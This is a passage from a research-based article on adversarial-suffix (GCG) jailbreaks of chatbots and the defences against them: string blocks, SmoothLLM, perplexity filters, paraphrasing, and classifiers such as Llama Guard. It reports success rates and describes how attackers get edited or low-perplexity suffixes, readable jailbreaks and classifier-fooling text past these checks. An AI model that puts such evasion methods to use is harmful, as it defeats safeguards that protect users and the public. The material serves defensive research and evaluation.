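On 10 August 2023, Elephant0991 posted a summary of the paper on Lemmy, a network of discussion forums. Another user, YaBoyMax, replied that the example suffix produced an instant error on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but that ChatGPT refused as usual if the suffix was missing even one character.

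A language model declines a request in words, so an error suggests that other software stopped the message first. That software apparently let the message through once a character was removed, as a block on the exact string would. The comment therefore supports the reports that OpenAI had added such a block. Strange punctuation can also crash a program, but then removing a letter from an ordinary word should not have helped.

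The edited string got past the block but did not work on the model. The edit may not have been the reason, since even the best single suffix in the July paper, unedited, failed on about half of the requests to GPT-3.5 and seven in ten of those to GPT-4. Chance also affected the results on Bard. According to a report in The Register, relayed in a reader's comment on Schneier's blog, a Google researcher said Bard could not reproduce the paper's examples. Kolter answered that "there is some randomness involved".

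Other writers suggested that other strings might work but did not report trying any. TechTalks' *Why universal adversarial attacks against LLMs are cause for concern* reported that most providers had updated their models to block the attack, but said there was "no guarantee" against another variant. Elephant0991 told YaBoyMax that people who could follow the research might come up with other strings. Either remark could refer to edited strings or to new ones.

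### How easily an edit breaks a suffix

In October 2023, Robey, Wong and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published better measurements in *SmoothLLM*, which tested how random character changes affect GCG suffixes. Intact suffixes got Vicuna to answer 98% of requests and Llama 2 to answer 51%. The researchers then inserted random characters into each suffix, replaced scattered characters, or replaced a run of neighbouring ones. Altering 5% to 20% of the characters at least halved the success rate in nearly every case. Altering 10% reduced it to below 1% for at least one type of edit.

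These suffixes were about 100 characters long, so even the smallest edits changed about five characters. The study does not show what happens when someone deletes a single character, as YaBoyMax did. Robey and colleagues also tested the suffixes on the same models used to find them. A suffix might be more or less fragile on a model that was not used to find it, such as ChatGPT.

SmoothLLM, the defence they built on this result, works as follows:

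1. Software makes several copies of the user's message and randomly alters a fixed percentage of the characters in each. It alters the whole message, because it cannot know where a suffix starts or whether there is one.
2. The model answers every copy.
3. An automatic check labels each answer as a jailbreak or not.
4. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, the user receives one of them. Otherwise the user receives one of the harmless answers.

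When the defense used more than six copies of the prompt, with characters replaced at scattered positions, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. With only two copies and 10% of characters replaced, the rate fell to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. The researchers also ran GCG against an imitation of the defended system, and the resulting suffixes did no better than ordinary GCG suffixes.

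Each extra copy requires another run of the model, and the model understands altered messages less well. With 20 copies and 5% of characters altered, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. On a different test, Robey and colleagues avoided such a loss by using the altered copies only to detect an attack and having the model answer the original message if they found none.

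The two-copy result also gives a rough idea of how often an edited suffix still works. With two copies, the attack succeeds only if both altered copies produce a jailbreak, so at least 13.9% of the individual copies sent to Vicuna must have produced one. That is hard to reconcile with a rate below 1% for edits of the same size to the suffix alone. Scoring errors may explain part of the gap, because some automatic judges count a complaint about "unrelated words and symbols" as a jailbreak.

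### Why chosen edits can still work

Despite SmoothLLM's success, an attacker may still be able to edit a suffix and keep it working. The defence relies on most random edits breaking the suffix, but an attacker can discard those edits and needs only one that works.

If each random edit independently has a chance *p* of leaving the suffix working, the chance that at least one of *n* edited suffixes works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. SmoothLLM with *N* copies fails only if more than half of them produce a jailbreak. The chance of that is the sum of C(*N*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ʲ over every *j* greater than *N*/2, where C(*N*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* copies out of *N*.

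If, hypothetically, one edit in five left the suffix working, SmoothLLM with ten copies would fail about 0.6% of the time, but an attacker who tried ten edits would have an 89% chance of finding one that worked. Even if only one edit in a hundred worked, an attacker who tried 100 would have a 63% chance.

Real edits are not independent, and the attacker has to test them to find out which ones work. Testing on ChatGPT sends OpenAI a series of nearly identical forbidden requests. The attacker can avoid this by using a downloaded model, but an edit that works there may not work on ChatGPT.

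GCG's search method is a good reason to think that some edited suffixes still work. It changes one token at a time, so a finished suffix often has a predecessor that differs by one token and was almost as effective. Nobody seems to have documented using such an edit to get around a block on a string in 2023.

The mathematical guarantee that Robey and colleagues offered for SmoothLLM assumes a stricter form of fragility: every suffix has a threshold, *k*, such that changing *k* or more characters always defeats the attack and changing fewer never does. They called this a simplifying assumption, and it cannot be literally true, because changing nearly every character of one working suffix can produce an unrelated working suffix of the same length. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaced the fixed threshold with probabilities, which allows for the possibility that an attack still works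 after some large edits. The original assumption is still a reasonable approximation for random edits, since they almost never produce another working suffix.

### New strings in 2023

In the article that reported the companies' blocks, WIRED said that Kolter had sent it "some new strings" that worked on both ChatGPT and Bard. It did not say whether its reporter had tried them or whether they worked on Claude. "New" probably meant unpublished, since Kolter's team, which he said had thousands of such strings, may have found these before the blocks began. Either way, other strings still worked after the companies blocked the published ones.

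In December, Kolter demonstrated the attack in public, after warning his audience that it worked about half the time on GPT-3.5 and was harder, though possible, on GPT-4. He asked ChatGPT for a tutorial on hot-wiring a car, added a suffix, and got the tutorial on the first attempt. This shows that the attack was still possible after more than four months, though one success cannot confirm his estimate.

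Even with the suffix, the model included some caution in its tutorial, stating that hot-wiring a car was illegal and that the tutorial was educational. It also credited an author whose name came from the nonsense in the suffix. Kolter said his team had not made the suffix for this request, so the demonstration is also a small example of universality.

Kolter did not say when his team had found the suffix. The suffix shares no distinctive phrase with the strings in the *Times* and WIRED, so a rule against those strings would not have stopped it. If the team had found it by July, the demonstration shows that the companies had not blocked every string the team had. If the team found it later, the demonstration shows that a new search still produced a working string.

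Kolter saw some hope for defenders. He had noticed that the search often produced some version of an instruction to write the opposite, a jailbreak people had already discovered by hand. Both the *Times* and WIRED strings contain one. He suggested that there might be fewer effective strings than the number of possible token combinations implies. If so, a pattern that matched common fragments would catch some unpublished strings, though it would have missed the one he used in December.

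### Adding manual work

Kolter reported success on Claude only with human help. He said a "little bit of manual engineering" broke Claude 1 again, but he did not say whether that meant rewording a request around a suffix or writing a jailbreak without one. His remark therefore does not show that a new suffix worked on Claude by itself.

Kolter nevertheless saw it as a reason to doubt Claude's defences. He thought an automated search should do at least as well as a person, so if a person succeeded where the search had failed, the search was not yet good enough. He may be right, but a person can also change the request or build up a conversation, while GCG in its usual form can only change the suffix.

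Before publication, the researchers had also combined suffixes with rewording, both to get the one Claude 2 answer that their paper shows and to retry the requests that GPT-3.5 had refused. Blocking a suffix would stop such an attack only if the attacker had no other suffix and the rewording did not work on its own.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Later studies tested newly generated strings on many more requests. GPT-3.5 remained vulnerable, but ordinary GCG strings rarely worked on newer commercial models.

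One result appears to contradict this. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) reported that a single string made on Llama-3, a small open-weight model, got GPT-4o to answer 76% of 50 requests that had not been used to make it. Their method, IRIS, can be added to an existing search. It makes an agreeable answer more likely and also weakens the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal.

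The 76% figure comes from combining IRIS with AutoDAN, an attack that starts from a handwritten jailbreak and refines it automatically. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, a workshop version of the paper, describes AutoDAN as a hybrid method whose prompts remain meaningful to a reader. AutoDAN alone succeeded on 56% of the requests to GPT-4o. The fully automatic combination of IRIS and GCG reached 22%, and plain GCG reached 2%. The 76% is therefore mostly evidence that machine-refined human writing worked, rather than the odd-looking strings of 2023. With only 50 requests, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

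Trying more GCG strings did not help against GPT-4o. When Huang and colleagues tried 50 plain GCG strings on every request and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate was still 2%. The rate was 70% on GPT-3.5 and 0% on o3-mini, a newer OpenAI model. The string behind the 76% result still got GPT-4o to answer 56% of a different set of 200 requests.

OpenAI's o1 models, which reason in steps before answering, returned an error for some of the IRIS strings. The researchers inferred that an input filter was rejecting them. Of 2,500 attempts on o1-mini, 538 succeeded, 1,023 returned an error, and the model refused 939. The best string passed the filter in 48 of 50 attempts and succeeded in 27. The errors resemble YaBoyMax's, but these strings were new, so a list of complete published strings could not have caught them, though a pattern that matched the handwritten part of the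 prompt might have.

Studies disagree widely about GPT-3.5, partly because researchers choose their strings differently. Huang and colleagues made 50 GCG strings on each of five open-weight models and picked the best string for each target model. The best strings succeeded on 50% to 92% of requests to GPT-3.5, but the team had picked them using the same 50 requests. The best string from Llama-3 succeeded on 50% of those requests and 20% of the requests kept aside for testing.

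The same comparison weakens the explanation that suffixes transferred to ChatGPT because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. If that were the reason, strings made on Vicuna should have done best. The best Vicuna string succeeded on 54% of requests to GPT-3.5, while the best string made on Mistral, a model from a different developer, succeeded on 92%.

Two studies from 2026 found higher rates on GPT-4o than Huang and colleagues had found for plain GCG. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), an evaluation of defences, transferred GCG strings succeeded on 12.7% of requests. *SALSA* (2026) trained a model to generate suffixes and reached 45%, but with a budget of 100 strings. For GPT-5, *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reported no successes at all with transferred GCG strings. The main results, in per cent, are:

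| Study | Strings | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | One plain GCG string | 20 | 2 | o3-mini: 0 |
| Huang and colleagues | One string from GCG with IRIS | 86 | 22 | Not tested |
| *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* | GCG | 98.3 | 12.7 | Claude Sonnet 4: 1.3 |
| *SALSA* | Budget of 100 generated strings | 99 | 45 | Not tested |
| *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* | GCG | Not tested | Not tested | GPT-5: 0 |
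| Hofer and colleagues | GCG, in commands hidden from an AI agent's user | Not tested | Not tested | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5: under 2 |

"Not tested" refers only to the strings in that row.

The low rates on newer models could come from the models themselves or from separate filters. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* attributes the low rates mainly to filters that check a commercial model's answers for harmful content. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot switch these filters off to test the model alone.

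Hofer and colleagues' results suggest that differences between models matter too. Strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B still succeeded 24% to 30% of the time on Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from the same family, but hardly ever on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers concluded that GCG strings now work mostly within one family of models. An attacker targeting GPT-5 may therefore need an open-weight model that resembles it more closely, or a different attack.

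Some other attacks did considerably better. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, an attack labeled "adaptive" succeeded on 12% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 with a single query and on 44% with the maximum number of queries. The extra queries raised GCG's success rate only from 1.3% to 2%. The strongest attack in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* had an 18.7% success rate on GPT-5, while every older attack tested on that model in the paper failed completely.

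## What does a perplexity filter catch?

A perplexity filter catches nearly every suffix that the released GCG code produces, but hardly any jailbreaks written in readable language. It doesn't need a list of known strings, because GCG suffixes generated today are as improbable as those from July 2023. It can also flag harmless messages, because some of them are improbable too.

Two teams tested perplexity filters on GCG suffixes within about five weeks of the July paper, and software companies now offer such filters. The evidence that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic ever used one to screen chatbot prompts is much weaker.

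### How the score works

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that a language model gives each token. For a text of *n* tokens:

PPL = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their negative natural logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. The average is 1.04, and its exponential, about 2.8, is the perplexity. The text is therefore about as hard to predict as a series of random picks from 2.8 equally likely tokens. If each token had a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would be 1,000.

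The simplest filter computes the perplexity of the whole prompt and blocks the prompt if the score is above a threshold. Because the score is an average over all the tokens, a long prompt can hide a short suffix. Suppose 180 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 30 come before a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 3,000. The whole prompt scores exp(0.9 × ln 30 + 0.1 × ln 3,000), or about 48, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also block many harmless prompts. If there were only 20 ordinary tokens, the prompt would score 300.

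Filters therefore often score a sliding window as well. The software scores tokens 1 to 10, then tokens 2 to 11, and so on, and uses the highest score. In the example, every window entirely inside the suffix scores 3,000, however long the rest of the prompt is. But a 200-token prompt contains 191 such windows, and one unusual window, perhaps containing a web address, is enough to block the prompt. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a method that assesses each token individually, taking its neighbours into account.

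*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different language models are not comparable, so a filter threshold chosen for one model is of little use with another.

### The first two tests

For *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (August 2023), Alon and Kamfonas ran the released GCG code on Vicuna for 50 hours and collected 1,407 prompts covering 67 harmful requests. They scored the prompts' perplexity with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and compared them with about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven public collections. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000, and all of those that mattered scored above 200.

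The exceptions were prompts that still contained the row of exclamation marks the search starts from. Their perplexity was below 18, because after a few exclamation marks another one is easy to predict. A meaningless string can therefore have low perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas set these prompts aside because they did not work as attacks.

Some of the ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Most of these were very short, whereas a GCG prompt is fairly long, because it consists of a complete request and a suffix. The researchers therefore trained a small classifier on two numbers, the perplexity of a prompt and its length in tokens. They compared it with plain thresholds using an F2 score, which penalises a missed attack four times as heavily as a false alarm:

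F2 = 5 × caught / (5 × caught + 4 × missed + false alarms)

With human-written jailbreaks excluded, a perplexity threshold of 400 scored 87.0%, a threshold of 1,000 scored 91.6%, and the classifier scored 99.1%. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 working GCG prompts in the test set.

Alon and Kamfonas gave no false positive rates, but their scores allow rough estimates. The test set contained about 26,000 ordinary prompts. If the threshold of 400 caught practically all the attacks, its score implies about 270 false alarms, or 1%. The threshold of 1,000 seems to have caught about 93% of attacks, with a false positive rate between 0.1% and 0.3%. The classifier's figures are consistent with a single false alarm. That would be an excellent result, but most of the study's 175,000 ordinary prompts came from collections of exam-like questions and instructions, and only about 7,000 came from people's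 conversations with a chatbot. The researchers themselves wanted data closer to real use.

A team at the University of Maryland got a much worse false positive rate. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, let five open-weight chatbots each score their own input. For the threshold, they took the highest perplexity of any harmful request in AdvBench, the benchmark from the July paper, without a suffix. They also tested a windowed version, which scored the prompt in chunks of ten tokens. The windowed filter caught every GCG prompt on all five models, and the plain filter missed only 1% on one of them. Both also blocked many harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard set for comparing chatbots:

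| Scoring model | Harmless prompts blocked, whole-prompt score (%) | Harmless prompts blocked, windowed score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1 | 14.8 |
| Falcon | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Guanaco | 5.7 | 16.2 |
| ChatGLM | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| MPT | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| Average | 6.3 | 8.9 |

The choice of threshold probably explains a good part of this. AdvBench requests are short, tidy English commands, and the filter blocked any prompt with a higher perplexity than the highest-scoring request. A higher threshold would have blocked fewer harmless prompts, and judging by the scores that Alon and Kamfonas measured, it need not have missed many more attacks. Jain and colleagues concluded that a filter that blocked one harmless prompt in ten would be "untenable" on its own.

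### False alarms in a million prompts

Because attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate is a problem for a perplexity filter, as it is for the moderation model that OpenAI may have tried. Suppose that a chatbot receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 contain an adversarial suffix, and that the filter blocks 99% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless prompts. It would block 99 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless prompts, so fewer than one in a hundred blocked prompts would be an attack.

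The result depends far more on the false positive rate than on the detection rate. The lowest rate that a software maker has published for this kind of filter may be the one in NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, a documentation page for the chip company's NeMo Guardrails toolkit. One of its checks caught 49 of 50 GCG-style prompts with a false positive rate of 0.04%. Applied to the same imaginary million prompts, the measured rates give these results:

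| Filter | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical filter, 99% detection and 1% false positives | 99 | 9,999 |
| Jain and colleagues, windowed filter, average of five models | 100 | About 88,700 |
| NVIDIA, check for odd beginnings and endings | 98 | About 400 |
| Alon and Kamfonas, classifier using perplexity and length (estimated) | 99 | About 40 |

Each team measured false positives on a different set of harmless prompts, so the rows can't be ranked fairly. A filter that blocks one in 26,000 well-written English questions may block a much larger share of the prompts people actually type.

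Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity scores in ordinary prompts that contained code, mathematical expressions, non-English words, misspellings or unusual symbols. Single words and short phrases also scored high, but one-word replies such as "yes", "continue" and "thanks" got no score because there was no earlier token to predict them from. NVIDIA warns that its checks are meant only for English and will produce significantly more false positives on other text, including code.

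A single typing error can be enough for a perplexity filter to flag a sentence. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the GPT-2 perplexity of "This film is good" as 136.60. Adding a second "d" to the end raises it to 1,044.97, which is above the higher of the two thresholds that Alon and Kamfonas tested.

False alarms would therefore be far more common for a programmer pasting in an error message, or for someone writing in a language rare in the scoring model's training data, than for someone asking for a recipe in good English. A company could allow for this by setting separate thresholds for code and for each language, but an attacker could then try to pass a suffix off as code.

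A company can flag a high-perplexity prompt without refusing it. Jain and colleagues suggested sending such prompts to another defence, or using the scores to help find malicious users. If the next check takes little time, 10,000 false alarms in a million prompts are tolerable.

### Changing the prompt instead of blocking it

The other defences that Jain and colleagues tested would suit that second step because they alter a prompt without refusing it. Like SmoothLLM, they rely on a GCG suffix being more fragile than an ordinary request.

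The paraphrasing defence uses a separate model, in this case GPT-3.5, to reword the user's message. The chatbot receives only the reworded version. GPT-3.5 usually restated the harmful request without the suffix, so the chatbot could recognise and refuse it.

Retokenisation leaves the words alone and changes how the software divides them. A chatbot's software normally builds tokens by merging short pieces of text into longer ones. The defence randomly skips some of these merges, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". Jain and colleagues got the best results by skipping 40% of the merges. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered, in per cent:

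| Model | No suffix | Suffix, no defence | Suffix, paraphrased | Suffix, retokenised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5 | 79 | 5 | 52 |
| Guanaco | 31 | 96 | 33 | 52 |
| Alpaca | 95 | 96 | 88 | Not tested |
| Falcon | 78 | 70 | Not tested | 78 |

Paraphrasing almost eliminated the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It could not help much with Alpaca, which answers 95% of harmful requests without any suffix, because removing a suffix restores only the resistance a chatbot already had. Alpaca's small improvement came from GPT-3.5, which did the paraphrasing and sometimes refused to reword a harmful request, so Alpaca received the refusal instead.

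Retokenisation did less, and it also made Vicuna answer more plain harmful requests, raising the share from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suspected that safety training had taught the model to refuse requests split into tokens in the usual way, and that this training worked less well on unusual splits.

Paraphrasing and retokenisation both made ordinary answers worse. Paraphrasing lowered the models' AlpacaEval results by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco, partly because GPT-3.5 occasionally answered a question instead of rewording it. With retokenisation, Vicuna's win rate on the same test fell from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%.

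Google DeepMind later saw no such loss from paraphrasing on a narrower task. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had a model reword emails before Gemini summarised them, and the average quality score rose from 0.287 to 0.305. They still expected a loss with complicated or detailed prompts. They also noted that paraphrasing delays every response because it must finish before the main model can start, whereas a filter can run while the model is writing.

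According to Science News, Aounon Kumar and colleagues at Harvard published an algorithm in September 2023 that systematically deletes tokens from a prompt and checks what remains. Eventually it deletes the whole suffix and leaves only the original request, which a safety filter or the chatbot itself can recognise. The method comes with a guarantee against added text, provided that the prompt is not too long. Long prompts take a lot of time because they require many checks.

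Jain and colleagues also tried training the model to refuse harmful requests. Generating GCG suffixes for the training data would have taken too much computation, so they mixed in human-written harmful prompts paired with refusals. The resulting models still answered 95% to 96% of harmful requests that came with a suffix. When the researchers also trained the model away from harmful answers, it ended up repeating the same word.

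### Searching for a suffix that passes

An attacker who knows about a perplexity filter can search for a suffix that gets past both the filter and the model. Zou and colleagues predicted that this would be no harder than attacking the model alone. Jain and colleagues tested that prediction by changing GCG's objective to give some weight to making the model agree and the rest to keeping the suffix's perplexity low.

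When the search gave low perplexity a tenth of the weight, the suffixes got past the whole-prompt filter almost every time, but only about one in five got past the windowed filter. With more weight on perplexity, the suffixes soon did worse than harmful requests with no suffix. The search seldom produced strings that both worked and looked ordinary.

The researchers then tried shorter suffixes. Suffixes of 10 tokens worked best, succeeding on 52% of requests on average, compared with 32% for the usual 20 tokens and 34% for 5. They also passed the windowed filter more often than 20-token suffixes did (32% versus 17%). At most about a third of the 10-token suffixes could have both passed the filter and worked, since those that passed did not necessarily work. That upper limit is far from zero, but well below the 79% and 96% that GCG had achieved on Vicuna and Guanaco without a filter.

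These attackers had full access to the scoring model. Jain and colleagues thought a realistic attacker would know less, since a company can keep its filter secret. They attributed the filter's unexpected strength to the difficulty of searching through text. An attacker can change an image by tiny amounts in millions of places, but a suffix has only a few tokens, and each must be swapped whole. GCG already needed 100,000 to a million times as much computing as an attack on an image classifier. They warned that better search methods might quickly make the search easier.

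Paraphrasing was less effective against the same kind of attacker. With full access to Llama 2 as the paraphraser, the researchers found an input that made it return all ten tokens of an adversarial string unchanged. They expected this to be much harder when the paraphraser is secret.

### Readable jailbreaks

On 23 October 2023, less than eight weeks after the Maryland team's September paper, other Maryland researchers led by Sicheng Zhu published a technique that produces intelligible text with a similar effect. Science News reported that this text passes perplexity tests. Tom Goldstein, who co-wrote the September paper, told the magazine that if attackers could also get round other types of defence, it might become "almost impossible to defend against these kinds of attacks".

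Every study that measured the effect on detection found it to be large. *LatentBreak* (2025) tested a filter with a ten-token window and a 0.5% false positive rate. The filter cut the success rate of suffix attacks to nearly zero, but a readable attack still had a substantial success rate.

*Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) compared natural-looking and unnatural prompts, both designed to make a model write excessively long answers. Its filter used a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of 735 prompts from real users. The filter flagged every unnatural prompt and two thirds of the natural-looking ones. Machine-made text can read well enough and still be less predictable than what people write. None of the attack prompts asked for anything forbidden, so the exact share of natural-looking prompts caught may not carry over to jailbreaks.

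Perplexity filters almost never catch jailbreaks written by people. Alon and Kamfonas included 79 human-written GPT-4 jailbreaks in their study, and their classifier missed all 23 of those in the test set. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) ran a larger test with 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord. They tried each prompt on six open-weight models with five settings of a windowed perplexity filter, and the filter flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records. The jailbreaks had lower perplexity scores than harmless prompts. Many were long role-playing scenarios, which give a language model plenty of context for predicting the next word.

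About 11.5% of those records were successful jailbreaks, compared with 13.3% of attempts without any filter. The filter blocked nothing, so the difference must be chance variation in the models' answers or in the scoring. The other defences in the study did no better on average. Success rates for single prompts ranged from 10.7% to 16.0%. SmoothLLM raised the rate on Microsoft's Phi-4 from 24% to 38%.

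*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of separate protective systems for chatbots, describes perplexity filters as limited to attacks with unreadable suffixes. Alon and Kamfonas had claimed no more than that, so this limit doesn't mean the filters failed at their original purpose. A filter of this kind blocks the easiest automated attack, in which someone runs the released code and pastes in the result. It doesn't stop handwritten jailbreaks, which were easier still.

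### Who uses perplexity filters?

NVIDIA's documentation for NeMo Guardrails, a free toolkit that companies use to add checks to their own chatbots, is the clearest evidence that anyone offers a perplexity filter for real use. Developers have to switch on the perplexity checks and set the thresholds themselves. GPT-2 Large computes the scores. When the detector runs on its own server, this takes 115 milliseconds on average on a graphics processor and about two seconds on an ordinary processor.

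One NVIDIA check measures the perplexity of the beginning and end of any message longer than 20 words and blocks the message if either value is above 1,845.65. NVIDIA set this default threshold by generating 50 GCG-style prompts and taking the second-lowest perplexity among them, so the check was bound to catch 49 of the 50. New GCG strings would probably score in the same range, but NVIDIA reports no test of this on the page. The 0.04% false positive rate is more informative because NVIDIA did not use the harmless prompts to set the threshold.

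The toolkit's other check divides a message's length by its perplexity and blocks high scores, so it flags long, fluent messages, such as the role-playing scenarios that ordinary perplexity filters miss. A GCG prompt would pass easily, since a 1,000-character message with a perplexity of 1,000 scores only 1 and the threshold is 89.79. The check caught 31% of a mixed set of jailbreaks and wrongly blocked 7.4% of harmless prompts. Conscientious users also write long, fluent messages, and NVIDIA found that many of the false positives resembled the instructions developers give to a chatbot.

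If the toolkit cannot reach its detector, it lets every message through and shows the user no error, so NVIDIA tells developers to monitor the detector. The business software company Red Hat also includes the toolkit in its OpenShift AI platform, according to its *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*. This makes the perplexity checks easy to get but does not show how many customers have turned them on.

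Shi and colleagues at Google tested a perplexity filter on Gemini, the successor to Bard. They were studying commands that an attacker hides in an email to make Gemini send private information elsewhere. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the filter caught 75% of emails containing unreadable strings without flagging any harmless email. On the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, it caught 68% with 1% false positives. When the strings were made on one of Google's open-weight models and reused against Gemini 1.5 Pro, it caught 90% with about 0.6% false positives. Measuring perplexity over windows of 20 tokens worked best, raising detection to 81% with no false positives, or 90.5% with 0.5% false positives.

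These rates are lower than those from 2023, perhaps because the strings were part of longer emails and the researchers allowed so few false alarms. The filter did poorly against commands in readable language. Shi and colleagues also warned that no single threshold or window size might suit every topic, because code, web addresses and mathematics naturally score high. The filter would need little extra computation, since a chatbot's own model already computes the probabilities it uses. The researchers tested it as one of several basic defences. They said that Gemini has further safeguards beyond the model, but not whether a perplexity filter is among them.

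None of the statements journalists quoted from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 2023 mentions perplexity. Google named a safety classifier, a different kind of system. When Science News asked OpenAI about the suffixes and related research, a spokesperson said only that the company was always working to make its models safer and more robust. The magazine wrote in early 2024 that perplexity filtering "could be built into a chatbot", which suggests it did not know of any chatbot that had it.

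ChatGPT's behaviour is better evidence, and it counts against a perplexity filter that blocked messages outright. The forum user who tried a published suffix in August 2023 got an instant error, but got an ordinary refusal after deleting one character. Both versions would have had nearly the same perplexity, so a perplexity filter cannot explain why only one caused an error. GPT-3.5 also answered prompts with unreadable suffixes in Kolter's demonstration that December and in Huang and colleagues' later tests. A filter that caught GCG strings as reliably as the perplexity filters of 2023 did would have stopped nearly all of these attempts.

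This reasoning applies only to GPT-3.5. The errors that some strings triggered on OpenAI's newer o1 models could have come from almost any kind of input filter. The reasoning also does not rule out the use that Jain and colleagues had recommended, in which a high perplexity score only flags an account for closer attention. The user would still get an answer and could not tell that the account had been flagged.

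## What do trained classifiers add?

A trained classifier can stop a harmful answer without recognising the suffix that produced it. An exact-string block catches only suffixes that someone has already listed, and a perplexity filter catches only those that look odd. A classifier learns from labelled examples what harmful requests and answers are about, so it can block text that nobody has listed and that reads normally. It takes more compute to run than a list, and attackers can search for strings that fool it, as they can with a chatbot.

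Google said in 2023 that Bard had a classifier for malicious prompts. Anthropic has since published much more detail about its own classifiers, including how it trains them and how often they fail. Nearly all the figures come from Anthropic's own tests, though it paid outsiders to do much of the attacking.

### Checking the answer

An input classifier reads the user's message, and an output classifier reads the chatbot's reply. Checking the reply often works better against adversarial suffixes, because weapon-making instructions look much the same whether the user got them with a GCG suffix, a role-playing story or no trick at all. A suffix in the user's message also cannot directly affect a classifier that reads only the reply.

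*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) lists GCG among the attacks that its output classifier mitigates, but supports this by citing earlier research on output filters, not a GCG test of its own.

An attacker can disguise the reply, for example by asking the chatbot to encode it. Kolter suggested in his December 2023 talk that an attacker could also get the chatbot to print an adversarial string before the harmful text, so that the classifier labels the whole reply safe. Both tricks are harder than pasting a suffix, because the chatbot has to follow extra instructions and still give a useful answer.

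Checking replies also has drawbacks for ordinary users. The classifier is usually a language model, so every reply takes extra computation. If it has to check the whole reply before the user sees any of it, the user waits much longer. If it checks the reply as the chatbot writes it, the user may see the beginning of a harmful answer before the software cuts it off. The classifier can also misjudge what a reply means, so it blocks some harmless answers.

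### Llama Guard

Meta released an early classifier of this kind, Llama Guard, in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe in *Llama Guard* how they built it from the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters. They took human-written requests from a 2022 Anthropic dataset and had a Llama model write replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team then labelled 13,997 pairs of requests and replies as safe or unsafe and assigned the unsafe ones to six categories, such as criminal planning and illegal weapons. Three quarters of the pairs went into training and the rest into testing.

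Llama Guard receives a conversation, written guidelines, and an instruction to assess either the user or the chatbot. It then outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated. A developer can change the guidelines without retraining the model. The probability the model assigns to its first word serves as a score, so the developer can also choose how strict to be.

On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 for requests and 0.953 for replies, where 1 would mean catching everything unsafe without flagging anything safe. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.764 and 0.769. Meta's test used Meta's definitions of harm, which favoured Llama Guard. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's tool scored slightly higher, 0.856 to 0.847. Neither test measured how well the classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

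Kolter's group ran GCG on Llama Guard the day Meta released it and found a string that made it label a request for bomb-making instructions as safe. Kolter said the same string made it label anything as safe. He acknowledged, "to their credit", that Meta had said it was not trying to resist such attacks. The Llama Guard paper also warns that attackers may be able to alter or bypass the classifier's judgement through its input. Even so, Kolter thought it very strange to have a moderation system that relied on people admitting that their content was bad.

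His group's target was easy to attack because Meta had released the parameters, so the group could run GCG on them directly. He gave no success rate and did not report whether the string also made a chatbot answer, which a real attack would require. But the demonstration shows that training a model to recognise harmful content does not by itself protect it from adversarial suffixes.

Llama Guard 2, the successor to Llama Guard, could apparently be fooled in plain English. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) got a long jailbreak past it by adding assurances that the messages were safe. The classifier is a language model trained to follow instructions, so it sometimes followed instructions from the attacker.

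### How Anthropic trains its classifiers from written rules

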